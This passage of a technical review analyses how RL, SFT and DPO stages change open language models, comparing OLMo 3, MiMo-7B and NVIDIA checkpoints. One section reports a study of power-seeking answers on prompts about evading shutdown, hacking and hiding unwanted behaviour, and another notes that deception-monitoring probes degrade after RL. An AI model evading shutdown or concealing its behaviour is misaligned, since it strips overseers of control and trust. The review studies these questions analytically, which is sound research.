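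GPT-4o is a stronger model than the judge that failed. Over-detection in the base model can't explain Mistral's rise from almost nothing, but over-detection in the trained model could, as could its longer responses, since Zeng and colleagues counted any response that contained the behaviour at least once. In the example they print, the trained model does substitute its solution back into the problem, find that it fails and try another. A blind human audit of Mistral's responses from before and after RL, with the base model prompted as well as possible, would show how much of the rise is real.

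## OLMo 3: a release with a checkpoint after every stage

Most of the zero-RL runs described so far started from Qwen models, and only Alibaba knows what text those models were pretrained on. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), by contrast, published OLMo 3's training data and code, along with a checkpoint from the end of each stage. Outsiders can therefore test the model themselves just before and just after RL, which they can't do with DeepSeek's Dev checkpoints.

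### What Ai2 released

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the base models in three steps:

- pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly the kinds of text that other open models use, plus a new collection of academic PDFs
- mid-training on 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve code, mathematics and general-knowledge question answering
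- long-context extension on 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B), after which the models can handle about 65,000 tokens at once

Post-training then splits into three branches. Think models are reasoning models and go through SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three types of training with different data, including function-calling examples and preference pairs that favour short answers. RL-Zero models go straight from the 7B base to RL. The release lists separate RL-Zero models for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, and one for a mix.

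The Think models are strong enough that the results are of interest beyond OLMo. The 32B version scores 80.6 on AIME 2024, almost the same as Qwen3-32B's 80.8. Alibaba hasn't released the base model of Qwen3-32B, so outsiders can't make the same before-and-after comparisons for that model.

Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage of the 32B model several times with different learning rates and other settings, so the public checkpoints are not random samples of what each recipe produces. If five settings were equally good and the developer kept the one with the highest score, it would score, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above a typical run. Measuring a stage's effect with the benchmarks that guided the choice will therefore overestimate it slightly. The 32B base has a similar complication because Ai2 merged the weights of two parallel mid-training runs.

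### Which pairs isolate a stage

| Pair of checkpoints | Training that separates them | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base and RL-Zero-Math | one RL run | RL effect from the base |
| Think DPO and final Think | one RL run | RL effect after SFT and DPO |
| Two steps of one RL run | part of that run | how the RL effect develops |
| Think SFT and Think DPO | DPO | effect of DPO |
| Think SFT and final Think | DPO and RL | their combined effect |
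| Base and final Think | SFT, DPO and RL | effect of the whole branch |
| RL-Zero-Math and RL-Zero-Code | a separate RL run for each | effect of the RL tasks, plus seed noise |
| Think and Instruct | different data at every stage | no single stage |

The difference between Think SFT and final Think includes the effects of both DPO and RL. It is easy to attribute it to RL alone because people often describe reasoning models as "SFT, then RL". DPO can also pass on other models' behaviors if those models generated the preferred responses.

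The RL stage of the Think branch is broader than the term RLVR suggests, since its prompts include general conversation and other tasks without checkable answers. Base to RL-Zero-Math and Think DPO to final Think therefore differ in the RL tasks as well as in the starting checkpoint. Subtracting one RL effect from the other doesn't give a clean interaction between SFT and RL. (Experiments that run one RL recipe from several OLMo 3 checkpoints come closer.)

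Comparing the base with Instruct SFT requires first checking the published training code and logs to see which checkpoint Instruct's SFT started from. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes Think and Instruct as two lines of post-training from the same base. If Ai2 instead started Instruct's SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint, the comparison would measure two rounds of SFT, the first of which included long reasoning traces.

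Other releases also include a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2, the previous generation, goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order as OLMo 3 Think, and took its SFT data from Tülu 3, an earlier open post-training project. Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, goes through SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage. Comparing its SFT and RL checkpoints shows the effect of RL right after SFT. In OLMo 2, RL starts only after DPO, so if RL has a smaller effect there, DPO may already have made some of the improvements that RL would have made.

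### Why RL-Zero is not free of distillation

RL-Zero skips SFT, but its base model has already trained on reasoning traces, because Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training. Long thinking traces usually come from reasoning models, so the OLMo 3 base may have learned habits that other models developed through RL, possibly including the frequent use of "wait" that it picked up in mid-training.

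Ai2 also chose the mid-training mix by testing both how good the resulting base model was and how well it responded to post-training. The same RL recipe could therefore easily achieve less on a base model chosen without the second test.

Ai2 did address the leaking of test and training problems. It filtered the RL-Zero data against the pretraining and mid-training data so that RL wouldn't merely bring back memorised answers. This makes OLMo 3 a better model than Qwen2.5-Math for studying random rewards, but it doesn't remove the influence of the traces.

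Because the mid-training mix is public, researchers can look up where the traces came from. They could also repeat mid-training without the traces and run the same RL on both bases. The difference between the two RL-Zero models would show how much RL depends on earlier imitation of reasoning text. The extra mid-training wouldn't be prohibitively expensive. For the 32B model, mid-training took about a day and a half on two sets of 512 GPUs. At Ai2's price of $2 per GPU hour, a run on one set costs at most about $37,000, and a 7B run would cost much less.

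### Keeping track of information in the prompt

Several groups have used these checkpoints to find the stage at which a property changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether models keep track of pairings in a prompt. Each prompt assigned one task to each of several named entities, added distracting text, and then asked for one entity's task. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right task from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds when the model answers wrongly, the activations carry information about the right answer that the model's output doesn't reflect.

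On OLMo 2 7B, nearly all the change came with SFT. The base model answered 194 of 400 prompts wrongly, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after RLVR. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The probe had little room left to improve, but the model's answers could still have improved, and RL reduced the number of wrong ones by only one. This is good evidence that RL contributed almost nothing to this skill in OLMo 2, though it doesn't show what RL could have taught the base model.

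RL-Zero-Code, the OLMo 3 branch trained with RL on programming tasks, showed a different result. With ten pairings per prompt, its share of right answers fell from 59.0% to 51.0% over 2,400 RL steps. No SFT or DPO comes between these checkpoints, so RL is the only stage that could have caused the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because each figure comes from 300 prompts and there was only one training run. If the prompts differ between checkpoints, the 8-point difference is only about two standard errors.

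Ravulapalli and Chadha say that a probe retrained at each checkpoint showed no trend over these steps, so that RL worsened the answers without a detectable loss of information in the activations. But they also report that the accuracy of retrained probes fell from 0.864 to 0.792 during RL with a coding reward, with a rank correlation of −0.89 with training step, which is a trend by ordinary standards. The two statements may refer to different probe set-ups, and the paper's released package doesn't include the raw data behind these results. It is too early to conclude that RL left the information intact.

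A probe trained on the base model and never updated lost more, falling from 0.864 to 0.714. Anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model for deception or other unwanted behaviour should therefore retest it after RL, even if it worked well on the starting checkpoint.

### Judgements that change at SFT

Laubrock compared probes with answers on other tasks, including whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. The measure is again d′, here applied to how well the model's relative preference for one answer separates the two classes of text. A d′ of 0 means no separation, and a negative value means that the model orders the texts the wrong way round. At 0.60, the model prefers "AI" more strongly for a randomly chosen AI text than for a randomly chosen human text about 66% of the time. For the negated statements,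 the highest measurable value is 4.54.

| Judgement and model | Base | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of textbook summaries, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Author of textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Author of newspaper texts, OLMo 3 Think | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Author of chat messages, OLMo 2 | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Truth of negated statements, OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
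| Truth of negated statements, Apertus 1.5 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Truth of negated statements, OLMo 3 Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

In each row, most of the change happened at SFT, though OLMo 3 Instruct on the chat messages is an exception, where the decline came at DPO. On the textbook summaries, the RL stage can be isolated for two models. In OLMo 2, d′ moved from −0.46 to −0.44 between the DPO checkpoint and the end of RL. In Apertus, it moved from −0.04 to 0.00 between SFT and RL. DPO can't explain why RL did so little in Apertus, because DPO came after RL there.

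The results for negated statements are more dependable than those for authorship. The gains on negated statements are several times larger than the changes in the authorship judgements, and they remain when the prompt gives the statement before the question. The authorship results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. OLMo 2's change from base to final model on the textbook summaries was −0.32 with the original prompt but +0.18 with a paraphrase, so the sign of that change is unreliable.

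Probes perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, although both models answered badly. To find out what SFT had changed, Laubrock copied activations from the SFT model into the base model on the same prompt. Copying the activations for the words after the statement, halfway up the network, was enough to repair the base model's answers. This fits the idea that post-training mostly teaches a model to use information it already has. But in OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82% of the repair, so SFT had also changed how the model represents negated statements.

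The OLMo 3 base model already judged these statements perfectly. Laubrock suggests that its pretraining data contained instruction-like material, which would match Ai2's account of mid-training. If so, a change that appears at SFT in OLMo 2 happened before post-training in OLMo 3. A finding about which stage produces a skill may therefore not carry over even from one OLMo generation to the next.

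Laubrock lists an RL-Zero model among the checkpoints but reports results only for branches that begin with SFT. Both OLMo 3 lines lost much of the base model's sensitivity on the newspaper texts at SFT. Results for the RL-Zero model would show whether RL alone preserves that sensitivity.

### The stage or its data

When a property changes at SFT, the training examples may matter more than the method. Laubrock tested this by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. Some runs added about 2,000 judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news article, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another. Each version had three seeds.

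| Average d′ on | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper texts | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels made the model much better at judging newspaper texts and textbook summaries but worse at judging chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship are different. The training method and most of the data were the same in all these runs. The claim "SFT lowers sensitivity to authorship" is therefore too general unless it includes which data was used, just as a claim about RL should include which reward was used.

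The original SFT data also support this. In OLMo 2's set, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, and none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. SFT improved the model's judgements of truth and mostly worsened its judgements of AI authorship. This evidence is only suggestive, because the runs without added judgements did not reproduce the decline that the official SFT caused. Those runs used about 2% of the conversations and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, and either difference might explain why.

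The Think and Instruct branches were also trained on different data, which limits what comparing them can show. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a smaller guaranteed sum. They varied the order of the options, described outcomes as gains or losses, and sometimes replaced stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, however the question was put. Conversational models were much more sensitive to order and wording. OLMo 3 7B Think belongs to the reasoning group and OLMo 3 7B Instruct to the conversational one.

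Ge and colleagues conclude from such pairs of open models that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference, and that other parts of the pipeline seem to matter little. This is plausible because choosing by expected payoff is a small arithmetic problem. But it doesn't show that RL causes the split, because both OLMo branches include RL. The most useful checkpoints for finding where the split arises are Think SFT and Instruct SFT. If these already differ as much as the finished models do, SFT is sufficient to produce the split, and the reasoning traces are the most likely cause. The test uses only three basic pairs of gambles and ten answers per condition, so it can sort models into broad groups but probably couldn't detect a small change between neighbouring stages.

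### Power-seeking answers over the course of RL

The most detailed series of OLMo 3 checkpoints comes from a study of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Some alignment researchers expect RL to strengthen this tendency, since it trains a model to achieve an objective. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo 3 7B Think with a benchmark of 76 prompts on themes such as evading shutdown, hacking and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

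They tested 16 checkpoints, including 13 from within the RL run. The table gives a selection, with the rates converted into numbers of prompts.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses, of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5 |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 |
| RL step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0 |
| RL step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7 |
| RL step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9 |
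| RL step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7 |
| RL step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1 |
| RL step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6 |
| RL step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0 |
| Final | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7 |

Alparslan and colleagues emphasise that the rate rose from 25.0% after SFT to 46.1% at RL step 200 and then fell below the SFT level. Measured from SFT, however, the series includes DPO. In numbers of prompts, the total change from SFT to the final model is

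−10 = (+10 from DPO) + (−20 from RL)

RL therefore lowered the count by twice as much as comparing SFT with the final model suggests. DPO appears to have raised the count, so someone who saw only SFT and the final model would get the sign of DPO's effect wrong. The evidence for this rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall during RL. Between SFT and DPO, 18 prompts changed to an instrumental response and 8 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. For the fall from DPO to the final model, the corresponding figure is at most about 0.2%, whichever prompts changed.

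It is doubtful that the early part of RL also raised the rate. The count peaks at step 200, 6 prompts above the DPO checkpoint, but it is 3 below DPO at step 175 and equal to DPO at step 275. The nine tested checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 28.9 instrumental responses, compared with 29 for the DPO checkpoint. The simplest reading is that RL had no net effect on the rate for the first 450 steps, despite one high measurement, and then lowered it steadily.

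The judging was also least reliable at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses, and at step 200 the two judges agreed on only 55.3% of them, which is hardly better than chance. GPT-4o labelled 46% of the responses instrumental, so a second judge that labelled responses without regard to their content would agree with it between 46% and 54% of the time, however often it chose that label. Agreement rose to 88.2% at the final checkpoint, though some of that is automatic when both judges rarely label a response instrumental.

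If the peak were real, the final checkpoint would show the opposite of RL's effect over its first 200 steps. Even without the peak, the result depends heavily on which step is measured. A developer who stopped at step 450 and compared it with the DPO checkpoint would conclude that RL has no effect on instrumental responses. Comparing it with the SFT checkpoint would instead suggest that RL increases them by 8 prompts, although DPO accounts for the whole increase. The use of "wait" in OLMo 3 RL-Zero also changed direction during training, so researchers with access to intermediate checkpoints should test several of them.

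The decline is real on this benchmark, but it may not reflect a change in the model's dispositions. Alparslan and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length before answering. If RL lengthened the reasoning, more of the final model's responses would have ended before the model reached a decision, leaving the judge less to flag. Repeating the test with a higher limit would settle this. On the 32B model, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end, which is again 10 prompts fewer. That makes the overall decline from SFT more credible, but RL's effect can't be separated from DPO's without the 32B model's DPO score.

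All the 7B checkpoints also come from a single RL run, so the steady fall after step 450 doesn't count as independent replication. The series supports only the conclusion that one RL run, starting from one DPO checkpoint, made OLMo 3 7B Think give fewer instrumental responses on 76 prompts. This counts against the claim that RL always strengthens power-seeking, though an RL run with other rewards could still strengthen it.

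## RL from different starting points: MiMo and controlled experiments

In OLMo 3, RL from the base model and RL after SFT and DPO used different tasks, so a difference between their effects could come from the tasks as well as the starting checkpoint. To isolate the checkpoint's effect, researchers need to run the same RL recipe from several checkpoints. Xiaomi came close to this with its MiMo-7B models, and other groups have compared RL from several fine-tuned checkpoints.

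### MiMo-7B's four checkpoints

*MiMo* (2025) describes Xiaomi's base model with 7 billion parameters and three models trained from it: one with SFT alone, one with RL alone (RL-Zero), and one with SFT and then RL. The weights of all four are public, so outsiders can calculate the effect of RL from the base model, the effect of RL after SFT, and the interaction between the two stages.

Kou and colleagues measured all four models' accuracy on MATH-500 and how often each model writes "wait". The table also includes Xiaomi's own scores on two benchmarks.

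| | MATH-500 (Kou and colleagues) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens (Kou and colleagues) | MATH-500 (Xiaomi) | AIME 2024 (Xiaomi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8 | 4.95 | 37.4 | 32.9 |
| SFT | 85.6 | 3.77 | 93.0 | 58.7 |
| RL-Zero | 76.4 | 6.62 | 93.6 | 56.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 87.6 | 6.65 | 95.8 | 68.2 |
| RL effect from the base | +10.6 | +1.67 | +56.2 | +23.5 |
| RL effect after SFT | +2.0 | +2.88 | +2.8 | +9.5 |
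| Interaction | −8.6 | +1.21 | −53.4 | −14.0 |

In Kou and colleagues' measurements, the finished model scores 87.6 on MATH-500, 21.8 points above the base. Xiaomi ran SFT before RL, and in that order RL accounts for 2.0 of those points, or 9%. If RL is counted first, it accounts for 10.6 points, or 49%. Averaging the two orders attributes 6.3 points to RL and 15.5 to SFT. This average assumes that RL followed by SFT would also reach 87.6, but the release has no model trained in that order.

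Averaging Xiaomi's MATH-500 scores in the same way gives RL 29.5 points and SFT 28.9, which raises RL's share from 29% to 51%. Most of the difference comes from the base model's score. Xiaomi's figure of 37.4 is also the base model's score on the MATH benchmark with four worked examples in the prompt, so it may come from a different test set-up than the other three scores. The trained models' scores also differ, probably because Xiaomi allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, while Kou and colleagues stopped most models at 8,192. RL-Zero scores 17.2 points lower in their tests than in Xiaomi's, and the SFT model scores 7.4 points lower. If the shorter limit cut off more of RL-Zero's answers, 10.6 points underestimates RL's effect when starting from the base model.

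The measured effect of RL after SFT depends much less on who measured it, and is either 2.0 or 2.8 points. The checkpoints before and after RL both write long answers that the grader can parse, so changing the prompt or length limit affects their scores similarly.

### Whether the ceiling explains the interaction

The SFT model scores 93.0 on MATH-500, so RL can add at most 7 points there, and a small gain is unsurprising. But RL also added much less after SFT than from the base model on AIME 2024, where the SFT model still fails 41.3% of the time. The same is true on AIME 2025 (11.1 points after SFT, 22.0 from the base) and on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems (5.5 after SFT, 16.2 from the base).

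Comparing the share of failures that RL removes partly corrects for the ceiling. In Kou and colleagues' MATH-500 results, RL removed 31% of the base model's failures and 14% of the SFT model's. On AIME 2024, it removed 35% and 23%. RL also removed a smaller share of failures after SFT on the other benchmarks in Xiaomi's comparison. The ceiling therefore accounts for only part of the interaction, and SFT had probably already produced some of the improvement that RL produces when it starts from the base model.

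The gains from SFT and RL overlap only partly. SFT alone and RL alone reached similar AIME 2024 scores, 58.7 and 56.4, and the two together reached 68.2. Xiaomi concludes that RL from the base model shows stronger growth, while RL from the SFT model has a higher performance ceiling. The scores support the claim about growth, but the claim about the ceiling depends on where longer training would end, which can't be determined from two finished runs.

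There is also the question of noise. An interaction is noisier than a single RL effect because it combines four scores and two RL runs. If RL varies equally from both starts, the variance is

2σ²_RL + 4σ²_eval/k

where σ_RL again measures variation between RL runs, and σ_eval variation between the k evaluations of a checkpoint. Xiaomi averaged its AIME scores over 32 attempts per problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a study of SFT and RL from the chip company NVIDIA, give a standard deviation of 1.2 points for an AIME 2024 score averaged this way. If MiMo's scores are equally noisy and σ_RL is 4.4 points, as large as the spread in the Greek fine-tuning experiment, an interaction has to exceed about 13.1 points to be significant. The AIME 2024 interaction of −14.0 barely does. The AIME 2025 interaction of −10.9 would need a σ_RL below about 3.6.

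### Whether the two RL runs were the same

Xiaomi describes a single RL recipe with 130,000 problems (100,000 in mathematics and 30,000 in code), only rule-based rewards, a modified version of GRPO and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. It doesn't give separate settings for the runs starting from the base model and the SFT model, so both probably used the same data and length limit. Xiaomi reports the batch size and learning rate but not the number of steps in each run. If one run was longer, that would change its RL effect and therefore the interaction.

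The shared problem set also suited the SFT start better than the base start. To remove easy problems, Xiaomi had an SFT version of MiMo-7B attempt each problem 16 times. It then dropped mathematics problems the model solved more than 90% of the time and code problems the model solved every time. The remaining problems would have been harder for the base model.

During training, the recipe also skips any problem that the current model always or never solves, since these give no learning signal. Two runs with the same recipe and problem set can therefore train on quite different problems. This difference results from the starting checkpoint, so it belongs in the RL effect.

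Neither starting point was free of other models' reasoning. About 10% of the data in the last stage of MiMo's pretraining was synthetic responses to mathematics, code and writing prompts, and Xiaomi used advanced reasoning models to generate its synthetic reasoning data. Xiaomi then ran SFT on about 500,000 samples that included distilled data. The effect measured from the base is therefore that of RL on a model already trained on many reasoning traces. That training would also explain why the base produces "wait" so often.

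### A different pattern for "wait"

SFT lowered the rate of "wait" in MiMo, and RL raised it from both starts. RL multiplied the rate by 1.34 from the base and by 1.76 after SFT. Its effect was therefore larger after SFT on either scale, the opposite of what happened with accuracy. Both runs ended at about 6.6 uses per 1,000 tokens. This recipe may move the word towards the same rate from any starting point, but two runs are very little evidence for that.

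Comparing only the base model with the finished model would show a rise of 1.70. This would understate RL's effect on the SFT checkpoint, because SFT had first lowered the rate by 1.18.

OLMo 3 shows the opposite pattern to MiMo. RL from the base model more than doubled the rate of "wait", while RL after SFT and DPO raised it only from 3.86 to 4.52. The RL tasks also differed, so they could explain the gap instead of the starting point. Still, the results conflict, so we can't generalise from either model about whether RL changes verbal habits more or less after SFT.

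### Several fine-tuned starts, one RL recipe

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested whether RL closes the gap between stronger and weaker SFT models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million samples, with answers written by DeepSeek-R1. They then ran RL on mathematics, starting from two of the resulting models and from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's distilled version of the same base model.

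The two NVIDIA models began 6.6 points apart on AIME 2024 and ended 1.6 points apart, so RL added 5.0 points more to the weaker one. The gap narrowed more than the weaker model's extra room for improvement would suggest. RL on mathematics raised the stronger model's score from 62.0 to about 71, removing roughly a quarter of its failures. If RL had removed the same share of the weaker model's failures, the gap would still have been about 5 points.

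Liu, Yang and colleagues averaged each AIME score over 64 attempts per problem, so each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The final gap of 1.6 points is therefore too small to show that the stronger start still had an advantage. The gap narrowed by 5.0 points, which is well above evaluation noise, but this result comes from one RL run per start. If σ_RL were 2 points, a change of that size could fairly easily occur by chance.

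NVIDIA's full pipeline, which adds RL on code, gives a second comparison. NVIDIA had earlier applied the same method and training data to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: start, gain from RL | Failures removed | NVIDIA's stronger SFT model: start, gain from RL | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5, +13.5 | 30% | 62.0, +10.6 | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0, +14.6 | 24% | 48.4, +16.4 | 32% |
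| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6, +14.2 | 23% | 48.8, +8.4 | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1, +10.0 | 15% | 43.8, +8.3 | 15% |

Here the weaker starting model gained more points on three of the four benchmarks. But RL removed almost the same share of failures from both models on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench v6, and a larger share from the stronger model on AIME 2025. LiveCodeBench v5 is the only benchmark where the weaker model clearly improved more by both measures. These results give little support to a rule that better SFT leaves less for RL to improve, but they do support Liu, Yang and colleagues' practical conclusion that a stronger SFT model ends up stronger after RL, since their model finished ahead on all four benchmarks.

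All of these starting checkpoints had already learned from DeepSeek's reasoning models. The experiments include no RL run directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they show how RL's effect varies with the amount and quality of distillation, but not how that effect compares with RL's effect on the undistilled base.

### When one recipe suits one start better

The gain from RL also depends on how well the training recipe is tuned to the starting model. In the same study, Liu, Yang and colleagues trained one SFT model with RL at three sampling temperatures. By the end of the second RL stage, its AIME 2024 score had risen from 62.0 to 64.6 at a temperature of 0.6 (a gain of 2.6 points), to 67.6 at 0.85 (5.6 points), and to 65.3 at 1.0 (3.3 points).

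They recommend choosing the temperature so that the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, stays around 0.3. SFT models can differ in entropy, so the same temperature may suit one starting checkpoint and hamper another. Using a fixed temperature shows how the same RL recipe affects each checkpoint, while tuning the temperature separately comes closer to showing how much each could gain from RL. The two approaches can give different estimates of how RL's effect depends on the starting checkpoint, so researchers should report which one they used.

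The measured effect of RL also depends on when training stops. NVIDIA's first RL stage limits responses to about 8,000 tokens. Scores fell during that stage and then recovered to nearly their starting level, so an RL effect measured at its end would be about zero. Yet skipping the stage led to worse results later. Liu, Yang and colleagues think the model learns to compress its reasoning during this stage, which helps once the limit is raised.

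### When SFT lowers the result of RL

In MiMo and the NVIDIA models, SFT on long reasoning text led to higher scores after RL. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with general instruction data. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5 and applied their zero-RL recipe, with identical hyperparameters, to checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with more SFT steps scored lower after RL.

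Ten steps did little harm, but final scores were substantially lower with more than 20. Each step used 512 examples, so 20 steps used about 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. A full pass through the dataset would have taken about 800 steps.

Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that RL brings the best gain when applied directly to the base model, without SFT, holds for their experiment but is too broad as a general claim. In MiMo, RL brought a larger gain from the base model, but the model with SFT had the higher final score. A likely reason the two results differ is that training on general instruction data leads a model to answer in a style that leaves little room for long reasoning, while training on reasoning traces produces longer attempts for RL to select from. Fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on each kind of data for the same number of steps, then running the same RL, could test this.

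### Starts with similar scores

Most of the comparisons so far start RL from checkpoints with different scores, which makes it hard to separate how good a checkpoint is from how it was made. Acikgoz and colleagues avoided much of this problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base either by SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-14B or by on-policy distillation from the same teacher. They then ran the same GRPO procedure on checkpoints from both methods.

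The SFT and on-policy distillation checkpoints started RL with similar accuracy, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 RL steps, models in the SFT group averaged 33.4% to 36.8% across seven mathematics and science benchmarks, while those in the distilled group averaged 38.5% to 43.1%. The SFT group had stopped improving by about step 100, but the distilled group was still improving when training ended, so a longer run would probably have widened the gap.

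A ceiling can't explain this, because the two groups had similar room to improve. The overall variety of the models' outputs can't explain it either, since the two groups' entropies overlapped and some SFT checkpoints started with higher entropy but still finished with lower scores. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation prepares a model better because it trains on the student's own responses, as RL does, which is plausible but untested. The experiment does show that matching two starting checkpoints on benchmark scores doesn't make the effects of RL on them comparable.

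The groups' final scores did not overlap, which is stronger evidence than one run of each would be. However, the runs within each group started from different checkpoints of the same preparation, not from preparations repeated with new seeds. If one SFT run had gone unusually badly, all its checkpoints might have been worse, as in a nested design with only one cold start. Repeats of the comparison with two smaller students would be stronger evidence than more checkpoints from the same preparation.

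The choice of checkpoint affected RL results even within one preparation. On-policy distillation reached its best accuracy at step 50, and RL from that checkpoint reached 43.1%. Later checkpoints were less accurate, though closer to the teacher's output distribution, and RL from them ended between 38.5% and 40.8%.

### Reversing the order

Acikgoz and colleagues also ran RL before on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation raised the base model from 18.9% to 29.2%, but when RL had first brought the student to 38.5%, on-policy distillation from the same teacher lowered it to 28.4%. Because the effect reversed with the starting point, there is good reason to distrust attributions averaged over both orders.

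The two orders also produced very different final scores, 28.4% when distillation came last and 38.5% to 43.1% when RL came last, so there is no single total to divide between the stages. The data changed with the order too, because the preparatory and final stages used different problem sets. The MiMo release doesn't show whether SFT after RL would have kept or removed RL-Zero's gains.

The teacher was only 3.6 points better than the RL-trained student. Distillation moved the student's output distribution closer to the teacher's, which was its objective, but the student's accuracy fell. On-policy distillation from this teacher removed the RL gains, though a developer who compared only the RL checkpoint with the final one might easily conclude that the gains had been fragile.

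### Planting a habit with SFT

Another way to control the starting point is to train a known habit into a model and see how RL changes that habit. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on 512 correct solutions in which sentences began with the word. Before the experiment, they predicted that RL after this fine-tuning would make "wait" more common.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens.

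The length limit was an obvious suspect. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward, which would favour any change that made answers shorter. Kou and colleagues made three checks:

- They counted only responses that finished within the limit. The rate still fell from 6.91 to zero.
- They planted the word with 64 solutions instead of 512, after which only 18.5% of responses reached the limit. The rate fell from 1.60 to almost nothing, with 2 uses in about 2.5 million tokens.
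- They repeated the experiment with 512 solutions and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Among finished responses, the rate fell from 7.45 to less than 0.01.

They had decided beforehand to conclude that RL penalised the word itself if less than a fifth of the original rate survived under the longer limit. The surviving fraction was 0.0003. This rules out the short limit as the main cause, but it doesn't show that writing "wait" made answers worse. The reward depended only on correctness, and GRPO discourages anything that is more common in wrong responses than in right ones. When Kou and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model under three limits, it fell into loops in 15% to 20% of its responses. If those loops contained the word unusually often, RL would have suppressed it along with them.

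A matched experiment by Kou and colleagues, with "Next" as the planted opener, suggests that part of the loss had little to do with the meaning of "wait". Under the short limit, RL cut the rate of "Next" to 12% of its earlier level in the model planted with "Next", but made the word almost five times as common in the model planted with "Wait". RL may have been moving the model towards its own default style and away from whatever a few hundred examples had added. Under the longer limit, the models planted with "Wait" and "Next" reached similar accuracy, 68.2% and 66.6%, and neither still wrote "wait" to any meaningful extent.

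RL doesn't always remove the word. Kou and colleagues' own recipe preserved most of the word's use in the OLMo 3 base, and Xiaomi's recipe increased it in MiMo. OLMo 3 picked up the habit in mid-training, so the habit may have been much more deeply established than one learned from 512 examples. The models also differ in size and family, so testing this explanation would require teaching the habit to copies of one base with increasing amounts of data, then applying the same RL to each.

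Planting a habit allows a stronger conclusion than comparing released models, because the researchers know which data produced the habit. Here, RL removed a habit that the reward did not score, so a finished model may lack a behaviour that its SFT data taught. The same design would work for dispositions that matter more for safety, such as refusing certain requests. Researchers would run RL on mathematics or code and test for the disposition at several training steps.

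### Stating an RL effect

The MiMo evidence supports the claim that Xiaomi's RL recipe raised MiMo-7B-SFT's AIME 2024 score by 9.5 points in one run. The gain was 23.5 points when RL started from the base model instead, and the NVIDIA temperature experiment shows that changing the recipe can also change the gain.

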